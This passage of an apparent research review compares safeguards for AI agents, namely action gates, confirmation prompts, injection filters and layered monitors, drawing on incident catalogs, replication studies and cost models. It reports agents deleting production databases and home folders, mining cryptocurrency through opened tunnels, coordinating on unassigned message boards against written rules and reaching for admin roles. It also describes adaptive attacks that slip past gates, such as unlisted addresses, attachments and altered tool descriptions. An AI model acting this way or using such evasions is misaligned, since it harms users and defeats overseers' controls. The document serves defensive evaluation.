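Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the replications with defenses taken from the incident report or the vendor's later fix. For 25 of these, they built an adaptive variant designed to get around the defense. The table totals their results across all five models.

| Defense | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm, adaptive variant |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Instructions or labels | 26 of 198 (13.1%) | 6 of 15 (40.0%) |
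| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (3.6%) | 98 of 352 (27.8%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (4.8%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

The tool-layer checks include lists of allowed or forbidden actions, narrow credentials and spending caps.

The table's first row mixes several kinds of defense, including spotlighting, rules in the system prompt, and a language model that monitors actions. None of the paper's examples for this group is a classifier that screens text for injections. The 13.1% is therefore not a miss rate for content filters, and the table does not show that action gates work better than content filters.

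Most of the difference between the first two rows also comes from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These two models follow untrusted text more readily than the others, and they account for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions with instructions or labels. For the other three models, harm occurred in 5 of 120 sessions with instructions or labels (4.2%) and 16 of 442 with tool-layer checks (3.6%), which is not a meaningful difference.

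The groups also ran on different incidents. Each model had 27 sessions with user confirmation, at three sessions per setup, so the perfect score comes from about nine setups. The pooled results do not show how often the same incidents went wrong without a defense. The five models caused no harm in 51 of the 108 replications even when undefended, so at least five of the 62 defended replications had no harm to prevent.

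Finally, the researchers chose each defense knowing what had gone wrong. Separate credentials for the live database are an obvious defense to anyone who has read the report of the Replit deletion, but a developer setting up an agent beforehand has to guess which of many possible hazards will matter. The low harm rates suggest that a well-chosen limit can work, but they are weaker evidence that developers will choose the right one.

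The adaptive variants show how a check can fail when it matches the form of an action rather than its effect. One check blocked the pages that a website's owner had asked automated visitors to avoid. When the researchers moved the data to an address the owner hadn't listed, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three sessions. Another check scanned outgoing messages for account balances but did not open attachments, so the researchers changed the task to request the balances in a spreadsheet file.

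More precise checks closed some of these gaps. In one replication, the attacker changed a tool's description after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, but in none of 16 when it depended on a fingerprint of the description, which the harness checked at every call.

Confirmation did well partly because the simulated user approved only actions the task had asked for and never got tired. The paid testers in Anthropic's study usually approved the dangerous command, so confirmation by real people could do far worse.

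GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without a defense. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent stopped to wait, or that the simulated user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which finished 21 of 27 (78%) with it and 154 of 234 (66%) without. Because the two sets contain different tasks, these figures cannot establish how much confirmation affects task completion for any of the models.

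### Flagged sessions under manual approval and auto mode

Real usage data avoids the problem of artificial tasks. Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. It compared sessions in which a person approved the agent's actions with sessions in auto mode, where a second model approves them.

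A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a live database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. A second scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. The rate was higher in manually approved sessions at every severity level Anthropic tested.

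This is some of the most relevant evidence available, because the Replit deletion would count as this kind of harm. But the comparison is between two action gates, one human and one automatic, so it cannot show whether either does better than a content filter. Auto mode also scans tool results for injections, and that scan may have prevented some of the harm.

Users were also not randomly assigned to the two modes. They had to opt in to auto mode at the time, and those who did may have had different projects, habits or levels of skill. The results could also differ because the safety systems flagged more sessions in one mode than in the other. If each mode produced 24 sessions with serious harm, but the systems flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 auto mode sessions, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic gives neither the number of sessions in each group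 nor the share of all sessions that its systems flagged, so nobody outside the company can rule this out.

The result agrees with the company's experiment on paid testers, which compared the human and automatic gates on the same commands. Together, the two findings make it likely that auto mode prevents more harm than prompts that users routinely click through. How much more it prevents in everyday use is much less certain.

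### Why incident catalogs cannot measure controls

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026, drawn from incident databases, company disclosures, security research, the press and court records. In 390 of the records, the sources did not report whether any safety control held or failed. Kumar and colleagues note that people seldom report controls that work, and they warn against using the registry to estimate how effective controls are.

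Incident records could mislead readers about how much harm approval prevents. Among 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, real harm occurred in 8% of the 25 involving agents that needed approval for important actions, and in 54% of the 59 involving fully autonomous agents. But 23 of the 25 records on agents with approval came from research demonstrations or reports of security flaws, which rarely have a victim. For the fully autonomous agents, 33 of the 59 records came from attacks in real use or failures without an attacker, where harm is usually why someone wrote a report.

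Kumar and colleagues recalculated the figures for the full registry as if each group had the same mix of sources. The shares became 41% and 45%. Even that comparison is weak, because it depends on very few records of real failures under approval.

A single publisher can also change the totals. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, and none of its records involved real harm. Removing them raises the overall share of records with harm from 24% to 31%.

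The registry also attributes a larger share of incidents to attackers than ROGUE-AI does. Of the registry's 81 records in which a generative agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, 44 were attacks or attempted attacks in real use and 34 had no attacker. In ROGUE-AI's catalog, 62 of 72 had no attacker. Part of the gap is probably because ROGUE-AI excludes agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, while the registry has a category for misuse.

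ROGUE-AI's catalog leaves out cases in which a user tells an agent to do harm, such as running a phishing campaign. Misuse filters are meant to stop those users, so the catalog provides almost no evidence about such filters. Its figures can still show that injection detectors would have missed most of the harm it includes.

The registry may have its own bias because its authors' employer sells security products for agents. They disclose this. A second person reviewed every record but could see the original labels.

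Selection also affects general catalogs of AI incidents. *The Law of Stop* (2026) examines roughly 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, and records what, if anything, stopped the system in each. In a large majority, nothing stopped it, usually because nobody had the technical means or legal authority to do so. But cases normally enter such a database because harm occurred, and a system that somebody stopped in time is much less likely to appear. These cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often attempts to stop a system succeed.

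### Open networks in 19 of 22 cases

A narrower review, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026), covers 22 incidents reported up to September 2026 in which agents acted beyond the limits their operators had approved. Nearly all came from evaluations, training or internal tests. The only one from ordinary deployment was the July 2025 deletion of a production database.

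In 19 of the 22 incidents, an environment meant to be isolated had open network access. This fits the case for sandboxes and network limits, since many of the agents could not have reached outside systems without a connection. But the review covers only runs that became incidents. If open access was equally common in harmless test environments, it would not explain what made these runs different. Closing the network would still have blocked many of the actions, though an agent might sometimes have found another route.

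Bouke describes the missing information with a simple formula. Let *a* be the chance that an agent attempts something outside its limits, and *b* the chance that the attempt succeeds. The chance of an incident is then:

*e* = *a* × *b*

Training the agent mainly lowers *a*, while sandboxes, permissions and action gates mainly lower *b*. One evaluation cited in the review recorded both. The agent attempted a forbidden action in 23 of 25 runs (*a* = 92%) and succeeded in 3 of those 23 (*b* = 13%). Reporting only the three successes would have made the agent look much better behaved than it was.

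Incident reports almost never include the number of blocked attempts, because people write them after an attempt has succeeded. Suppose one company's gate blocks 990 of 1,000 harmful actions, and another company has no gate but its agents attempt only ten. Both companies would have ten incidents, so their public records would look the same. Evaluations could supply the missing figures, but only 23 of the 102 that Bouke reviewed even partly distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones.

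In some incidents, the agent's way to stop was also broken. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, but the command was misconfigured and failed. The agent then tried to give up seven more times. Someone who saw only the outcome would count this as an agent that kept going.

Wang and colleagues tested how much a shared connection matters by recreating the first step of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI's agents began coordinating on a message board that nobody had assigned to them. They ran 70 agents on an offline network, half of which lacked a key they needed to finish their task. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of those 35 used it to ask for their key. When the file listed a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

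A written rule did not have the same effect. In another run, the prompt forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That prompt also mentioned scoring, which may have added pressure, so the two runs are not directly comparable. The second result is still good evidence that a written rule can fail where removing a connection would work.

### Nine incidents and the rules that might fit them

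*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that provides an agent deposits money and promises that the agent will follow certain rules. If the record of tool calls shows that the agent broke a rule, the user gets paid. The rules resemble those of an action gate, but the scheme checks them after the agent has acted. The paper considers which rule could have flagged each of nine reported incidents.

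| Incident | Rule that could have flagged it | What could defeat the rule |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Replit's agent deleted a live database | Destructive calls need permission | The provider did not list the database tool as destructive |
| An OpenClaw agent deleted a Meta safety director's emails | Destructive calls need permission | A shell command did the deleting, so the record lacks the emails |
| A GPT-5.6 Sol agent deleted a user's home folder | The exact command needs permission | The command does not reveal which files it will delete |
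| Alibaba's ROME agent opened a network tunnel and mined cryptocurrency | Connections may go only to listed hosts | A shell command opened the tunnel |
| OpenAI agents exchanged messages through a software repository | The agent may only read from the repository | The record does not distinguish reading from writing |
| A bot acting on a message from Grok sent an attacker about $150,000 in tokens | Payments have a cap and approved recipients | The record lacks the recipient or amount |
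| The agent Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about $450,000 in tokens instead of about $320 | Payments have a cap | The record lacks the amount |
| An OpenAI agent uploaded a workbook to a public site | Data may go only to listed recipients | A script did the uploading |
| An agent published an attack on a developer who had rejected its code | None | Judging the article takes interpretation |

A rule could therefore have applied to eight of the nine cases, and in many of them a gate could have applied it before the action ran. A payment cap would have worked in both the Grok case, which involved an attacker, and the Lobstar Wilde case, which was reported as an error. Only the Grok case clearly involved a planted instruction, and it was in Morse code, which a text filter might not recognize.

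As the last column indicates, these are possibilities. In several cases, the agent could have done the same thing through a shell command, whose text may not reveal its effect. The OpenAI agents used a repository they had permission to contact, so an ordinary list of approved sites would have let them continue. The researchers also chose the rules after learning how each incident happened, as Wang and colleagues did with their defenses.

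Benchmark results suggest that such rules miss many violations in practice. Across three benchmarks, they flagged 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation and 6.7% of the runs that didn't. Changing the harness to record details such as the user's consent in a fixed format raised the share of violations caught to 79.8%, while false alarms rose only slightly, to 7.4%.

### Attacks that leave no incident

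Incident counts may understate the value of content filters. If a filter removes a hidden instruction, or the model ignores it, the agent carries on and nobody reports anything. Two of the 72 harmful incidents were prompt injections, which could mean that filters are unnecessary or that the existing defenses work very well.

Attackers are certainly planting instructions for AI systems in web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched pages from 1.2 billion web addresses, along with two other sources, and confirmed about 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. Many served the website's own interests, such as promoting a business, protecting its content or detecting AI visitors.

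The researchers then ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models processed pages containing such instructions. Smaller models followed the instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept its original structure. Most such attempts would therefore fail and produce no incident to report.

Google also found injections when it searched an archive of the public web. Most were pranks, attempts to influence search results or efforts to keep AI agents away. A few tried to steal data or delete files, but these were simple, and Google found little sign of attackers using the advanced methods that security researchers had published. Malicious injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's search left out most social media, and neither study covered private email, where a targeted attack would be more likely.

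These studies support the objection, but they do not show that filters prevented the harm. Khodayari and colleagues' trials measured how the models themselves responded to the pages. In ROGUE-AI, the five current models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions that rebuilt published injection attacks on real products, with no added defense. The injected text reached the model in 108 of the 166 sessions with logs, so the model often received the instruction and did not follow it. The researchers later reproduced five of eight such attacks on an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, after adjusting them. A filter probably adds more protection to an agent with a weaker model.

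Successes of action gates also often go unreported. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped one of its internal agents from shutting down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. The agent had also prepared deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of processors. Another agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but tried to use a role with full administrative control. No public catalog would have counted these cases if Anthropic had not described them.

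Incident reports therefore cannot show how much harm each check has prevented. They are more useful for deciding where to add protection, because they describe harm that got past whatever defenses were in place. In ROGUE-AI's catalog, most of that harm came from agents that had read no hostile instruction, so a better injection detector would not have prevented it, but a limit on what the agent could delete, pay or send might have.

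That balance could change if attackers improve. The catalog lists 50 incidents with an attacker in 2025 and 59 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents without one rose from 13 to 77 over the same periods. These counts depend on what people chose to report. A company that runs both kinds of check could get better evidence by logging every blocked attempt and, in a safe environment, turning off one of the checks for a random share of sessions to see what happens.

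## What each check costs, and what a second one adds

A company that logged every blocked attempt would still have to decide whether the blocks were worth their cost. One way is to put a dollar value on the prevented harm, the running costs and the interruptions, and then divide:

harm caught per dollar = *prH* / (*c* + (1 − *p*)*fB*)

Every term refers to a single action that the check examines:

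- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *r* is the share of harmful actions the check catches, or one minus its miss rate.
- *H* is the average harm that a harmful action does if it goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of running the check once.
- *f* is the false-alarm rate.
- *B* is the cost of blocking one harmless action.

The fraction divides the average harm prevented per action by the running cost plus the average cost of wrong blocks. It includes the factor (1 − *p*) because only a harmless action can be wrongly blocked. A check that scores above 1 prevents more harm than it costs.

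A catch counts toward *r* only if the harm can still be prevented. A filter on the final reply might detect every wrongly deleted branch, but its *r* for deletions would be zero because it runs after the branches are deleted.

Delay is part of *c* whenever somebody is waiting. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour, each second costs about 1.7 cents, so the 33 seconds per call that Fayyazi and colleagues measured for their monitoring model would cost 55 cents. The same delay might cost almost nothing in a job that runs overnight. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Shield to Target* that hostile text can also multiply the computing a reasoning guardrail uses by 13 to 63.

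*B* depends on what happens after the block. Anthropic writes that a wrong block in auto mode "costs a single retry", because the agent usually finds another way. If a rule makes the task impossible, the whole task is lost, as happened with most of the Slack tasks behind NOMOS. In some jobs a wrong block can be worse than an attack. *SentryBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in public-safety work, assigns separate costs to missing a real emergency and taking an unwarranted action. It includes a proof that a more cautious agent does more harm overall if the emergencies it misses are more harmful than the attacks it avoids.

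### A worked example with auto mode

The values of *r* and *f* come from Anthropic's March 2026 tests of auto mode. The other values are assumptions: one action in 100,000 is harmful, a harmful action does $5,000 of damage, and a wrong block costs $0.50. The quick filter costs $0.001 per action, and following it with the reasoned review raises the average to $0.002. The table shows the results for 100,000 actions.

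| | Quick filter alone | Quick filter, then reasoned review |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Harm prevented | $4,670 | $4,150 |
| Cost of running the check | $100 | $200 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 8,500 | 400 |
| Cost of wrong blocks | $4,250 | $200 |
| Harm caught per dollar | about $1.07 | about $10.40 |

False alarms account for nearly all of the difference. The quick filter would return only $1.15 per dollar even if it caught every harmful action, and only $1.10 if it cost nothing to run. The sample of 52 overeager actions is small, but the two-step check would still return between about $8.75 and $11.40 per dollar if its true miss rate were anywhere between 9% and 30%.

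The assumed running costs are rough. *Think Before You Act* (2026) lists the October 2026 price of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, as $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens. At that price, reading 1,000 tokens costs $0.001, and reading the record of a long session would cost more. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (2026) used a reviewer that cost $72 per million requests, or about $0.00007 each. If both of auto mode's checks cost four times the assumed amount, the quick filter would return $1.00 and the two-step check $4.15.

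In August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging users on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans for the extra tokens that auto mode's check uses, so for them *c* is only the time they wait. That could still be the largest cost. If their time is worth $60 an hour, an average wait of about 2.4 seconds per checked action would cancel the two-step check's net benefit.

The result is also sensitive to *B*. If each wrong block ended an overnight job and cost $20 to fix, the two-step check would lose money, returning about $0.51 per dollar.

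### Rarer and costlier harm

The return is proportional to *p* times *H*, so it falls by the same amount whether harm is a tenth as likely or a tenth as large. The next table keeps every other value from the example and adds the net benefit, which is the harm prevented minus all costs.

| Chance of harm | Average harm | Return per dollar, quick filter | Return per dollar, two-step | Net benefit per 100,000 actions, quick filter | Net benefit per 100,000 actions, two-step |
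| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $5,000 | $0.11 | $1.04 | −$3,883 | $15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500 | $0.11 | $1.04 | −$3,883 | $15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $5,000 | $1.07 | $10.40 | $320 | $3,750 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $5,000 | $10.74 | $104 | $42,350 | $41,100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $500,000 | $107 | $1,038 | $462,650 | $414,600 |

The two-step check returns nearly ten times as much per dollar in every row, but the quick filter leaves the developer better off in the last two rows, because catching an extra 10% of harm is worth thousands of interruptions when harm is common or expensive enough. Under these assumptions, the quick filter becomes the better choice when expected harm exceeds about $38,000 per 100,000 actions, or about one harmful action in 13,000 if each does $5,000 of harm. At the much higher rate of 10 in 10,000, the reasoned review would pay for itself only if the average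 harm were below about $380.

In practice, the quick filter would become unusable before then. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach auto mode's limit of 20 refusals per session after about 235 harmless calls, compared with 5,000 at 0.4%. At the higher rate, each wrong block would set the agent back by much more than a retry.

*H* is probably the hardest value to estimate because a few disasters can dominate the average. The agent Lobstar Wilde sent roughly $450,000 to a stranger, which equals 90 losses of $5,000. A developer could guess less by estimating *H* separately for payments, deletions and messages.

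Separate estimates also help a developer decide which calls to check. Suppose only five calls in every 100 can do damage, and the two-step check examines only those. Skipping the other 95 gives up no protection, and *p* is 20 times higher among the checked calls. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 0.4%, the return would rise from about $10 to $208 per dollar. But harmless deletions look more suspicious than harmless file searches, so nearly all the false alarms may already come from the risky calls. In that case, the developer saves only on running costs, and the return rises to about $20.

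### False alarms over a long session

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 harmless calls has a 55% chance of at least one wrong block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), if the errors are independent. The expected number of wrong blocks is 0.8, which at $0.50 each would cost only 40 cents. With the quick filter alone, the expected number is 17, and the first would probably occur within eight calls. Keeping the chance of any wrong block below 5% over 200 calls would require a check that wrongly blocks no more than one harmless call in about 3,900.

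Real errors are unlikely to be independent. A project that relies on an unusual tool may set off the same false alarm all day, while most other projects set off none. The average false-alarm rate stays the same, but the interruptions fall on fewer people, who may then turn the check off.

A filter on the final reply runs only once per task. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it would interrupt far fewer of these 200-call tasks than a check on every call with a 0.4% rate. Each false alarm does more damage, though, because the user loses the result of finished work.

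Moving a check can also change its false-alarm rate. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested the same filters at two points in agents that carry out physical tasks. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.68% of safe tasks when applied to the agent's input and 18.39% when applied to its detailed plan. The paper suggests that action verbs look riskier out of context. Llama Guard was built to classify conversations, so the result is a reason to avoid reusing a text filter to check actions, but a filter designed for actions may do much better.

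### Delay and computing at each point

The table collects costs measured at different points in the loop. For Constitutional Classifiers++, the figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which *Exstill* (2026) quotes.

| Point | Check | Delay | Computing or money | Test conditions |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Request | Probe on Beam | 97 ms more before the first token | 4.8% less output | 64 simultaneous users, probe sharing a processor with the model |
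| Request | NeuroFilter | 0.055 ms per prompt | Reuses the model's activations | Single prompts |
| Request | Llama Guard 4 | 381 ms per prompt | Runs a separate model | Same prompts as NeuroFilter |
| Reasoning | Internal readout | 32–97 ms per action | About a hundred-millionth of the agent's turn, for the score alone | Four open-weight agents with simulated tools |
| Reasoning | Monitoring model | 33 s per action | 4–64 times the agent's turn | Same agents, about 4,000 tokens read per action |
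| Tool call | Open Agent Passport | 53 ms per call | Not measured | Median of 1,000 requests to the cloud service, without network time |
| Tool call | Caper | About 3 s per decision | Not measured | Coding tasks in a sealed container |
| Tool call | A person with a detailed prompt | 33 s per request | The person's time | Median for 20 volunteers |
| System call | AgentBouncer | 47 s per task | $0.0036 per task | Coding tasks that otherwise took about a minute |
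| Reply | Constitutional Classifiers++ | Not measured | About 1% of the model's computing | Claude Opus 4.0 traffic |
| Reply | AgentDoG 1.5 | 8–10.5 s per reply | 380–490 tokens written | 4-billion-parameter version |

Only a few of these figures are directly comparable. NeuroFilter and Llama Guard 4 were run on the same prompts, and the internal readout and the monitoring model were run on the same actions. The other figures differ in hardware, text length and unit. AgentBouncer's 47 seconds cover a whole task, while Caper's three seconds cover one decision, so Caper would take longer on a task with more than about 16 checked calls. The percentages aren't directly comparable either, because Beam's 4.8% is lost output and Claude's 1% is added computing.

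The largest differences in checking time would remain on any hardware. A fixed rule or a readout takes a fraction of a second per action, while a large model that reasons at length takes tens of seconds.

### Cheap checks in front of expensive ones

Staging checks, as auto mode does, reduces *c*, but the first check can account for most of what remains because it runs on everything. For the first stage of Constitutional Classifiers++, Cunningham and colleagues initially tried a language model about a third the size of the second-stage classifier. It sent only about 10% of the traffic to the second stage but used roughly 77% of the system's computing. Replacing it with a probe, along with the other changes in the final system, cut total computing by about a factor of eight.

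Screening requests with a small language model before a full review may save little money if the full review is already cheap. In *Fast Models, Slow Evidence*, one call to the small model cost 20% as much as a full review, and using both was only 4.3% cheaper than fully reviewing every request. The combination was faster, because the small model released 34% to 41% of requests in about 0.3 seconds, while a full review took several seconds.

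Fayyazi and colleagues propose the same arrangement for agents, in which the readout screens every action and a slower monitor or a person judges the ones it flags. If the readout flagged one harmless call in ten, the average wait would fall from 33 seconds to about 3.4 seconds.

If an expensive check runs only on what a cheap one flags, it never examines what the cheap one lets through, so some developers run the expensive check on everything. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI monitors all tool-using work by outside users of its Astra model for misaligned behavior, and acknowledges that the computing cost is significant.

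### When a second check catches more

The second step in auto mode is meant to reduce false alarms. A developer who wants to catch more harm needs to let either check block an action on its own instead. Harm then gets through only if both checks miss it, but a false alarm from either one stops harmless work.

If the two checks make their mistakes independently, their miss rates multiply. Two checks that each miss 10% would together miss 1%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂:

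joint miss rate = *m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two checks' misses on the same inputs. If *ρ* is 0, the chance that both checks miss is the product of their miss rates. If the two miss rates are equal and *ρ* is 1, both checks miss the same cases and the second catches nothing more.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often action gates fail together. The test used 560 written examples of actions a gate should block, a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four language models as judges.

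| Pair of checks | Miss rates alone | Predicted if independent | Measured together |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The second pair has a correlation of about 0.43. By Yang's measure, any two judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent checks, while the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1. Both ranges treat a referral to a person as a miss. Using a judge from another company gave no clear advantage. This fits research cited in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) showing that models from different providers make correlated errors.

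The value of a second check depends heavily on how correlated its errors are with the first's. If a developer added a second gate with the same 17% miss rate and costs as auto mode's two-step check, it would cost about $400 per 100,000 actions. If its errors were independent of the first gate's, it would prevent a further $706 of harm, or about $1.76 per dollar spent. With a correlation of 0.43, it would prevent about $402 and barely break even. Both returns are well below the first gate's return of about $10.40 per dollar, because the second gate can catch only the harm the first one missed.

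A check's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what it adds to other checks. Yang improved the rules so that their miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but every group of three judges had already caught the extra cases. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, yet it caught a few that three judges had let through.

How much rules catch depends on what they cover. The rules missed 53% of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other areas they did not target. The sample was also too small for Yang to conclude that rules and judges are independent, and the tests included no attacker who adapted to the gates.

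An attacker who knows the defenses can look for weaknesses they share. Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around an older open model, Vicuna-7B, and ran attacks designed to beat them. Without a safeguard, 74% of the attacks succeeded. One safeguard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, cut that to 3%, and another cut it to 65%. The other five made no measurable difference. A different kind of attack got past the best safeguard 19% of the time. In a test designed to provoke refusals, the full set of safeguards wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with the 60% estimated by combining their individual figures.

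Checks can also miss the same things for ordinary reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in another script. If the filter on requests can't read it, the filter on replies probably can't either, so adding the second filter doesn't help users who write that way.

The surest way to make checks fail independently is to give them different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that errors were more independent between a probe on the model's activations and a separate text classifier than between two text classifiers, and that the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone. Anthropic's injection scanner and action gate also use different evidence, since only the scanner reads tool results. For an injection to succeed, the scanner must miss it or the agent must follow it despite the scanner's warning, and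 the gate must then accept the resulting tool call.

That combination works no better than the gate alone for the branch cleanup. The list of branches contains no hostile instructions for the scanner to detect, so the scanner misses every overeager deletion and the combined miss rate stays at the gate's 17%. A rule that sends every deletion on the shared server to a person would add protection because it doesn't depend on how the gate interprets "clean up", although the person might still approve the deletion without reading it.

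### Layered defenses in practice

*Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, November 2025) tested three defenses by adding them one at a time to systems that look up documents before answering. The first filters the documents by comparing them with known attacks. The second marks off the documents in the prompt and warns the model about them. The third checks the answer before the user receives it. The test included 847 attacks on seven models.

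| Defenses in place | Attack success | Harmless documents flagged | Task performance kept |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| None | 73.2% | 0% | 100% |
| Document filter | 41.0% | 8.2% | 97.1% |
| Plus marked prompt | 23.4% | 6.4% | 95.8% |
| Plus answer check | 8.7% | 5.7% | 94.3% |

Each layer stopped a good share of the attacks that had got past the earlier ones. False alarms fell as layers were added, which couldn't happen if every layer could block material on its own. Ramakrishnan and Balaji explain that the answer check can clear harmless material that the filter had treated too harshly.

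The document filter added about 23 milliseconds per lookup, and the answer check added 45 milliseconds per answer. Together, that was about 2.1% of GPT-4's average response time of 3.2 seconds. An agent that looked up 100 documents would wait 2.3 seconds for the filter, and on a faster model the same delay would be a larger share of the response time. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.1, were already old at the time, and the attacks were not adapted to the defenses. The low delay is therefore more likely to hold for current agents than the 8.7%.

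*MAS-Guard*, a more recent system that Kachuee, Htut and colleagues (2026) tested in October 2026, assigns a separate check to each type of event. One check looks for injected instructions in the user's request, and another does the same for tool results. A third examines tool calls that are not marked as read-only and judges whether the user wanted them. When they flag something, the first two block it and the third asks for confirmation. When several agents work together, MAS-Guard can also check the messages between them, using a model that compares each message with a written description of the sender's and receiver's roles.

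The published results separate the event checks from the message checks but combine the three event checks, so they do not show which type of event contributed most. The table gives attack success with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent's model. It leaves out one benchmark on which almost no attack succeeded even without a defense, but the overall figures include it.

| Benchmark and kind of attack | No checks | Event checks | Message checks | Both |
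| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| ASB: injected text triggers a harmful tool | 44.6% | 15.0% | 36.6% | 14.2% |
| OverThink: planted puzzles waste computing | 34.5% | 0.0% | 34.6% | 0.0% |
| ACIArena: harmful instructions spread between agents | 24.0% | 23.8% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| AgentLeak: agents leak private data | 23.1% | 10.2% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| TAMAS: mixed attacks on teams of agents | 7.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
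| Overall | 27.1% | 7.8% | 21.7% | 5.1% |

The message checks halved the number of successful attacks on ACIArena, where the event checks added nothing. A developer who measured only the overall rate might miss this and conclude that the message checks were hardly worth running, since they added nothing on OverThink, which has only one agent. On AgentLeak both kinds of check worked, but their effects partly overlapped. If they had stopped attacks independently, about 2.5% of attacks would have succeeded, but the measured rate was 4.4%.

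Adding fixed rules about which agents may communicate, and in what format, brought the overall rate down to 4.8%. Those rules alone only reduced it from 27.1% to 26.4%, because most of the attacks used permitted routes and formats. This differs from Yang's result because Yang's rules checked the text of each action for danger, while these mostly checked whether a message was allowed.

Task success was 48.4% with the full system and 50.0% without it, a difference within the margin of error. Simple markers around outside text worked better here than in earlier tests. They cut the overall attack success rate to 9.0% without an extra model, but task success fell to 45.1%. On AgentLeak, a list of the data each task was allowed to use helped MAS-Guard's message checks. A company would have to write such lists itself and keep them up to date.

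Kachuee and colleagues put the cost of their main experiments at about $14,000. That total covers the agents, all the defenses they compared and the models that graded the results, so it doesn't give a value of *c* for any single check.
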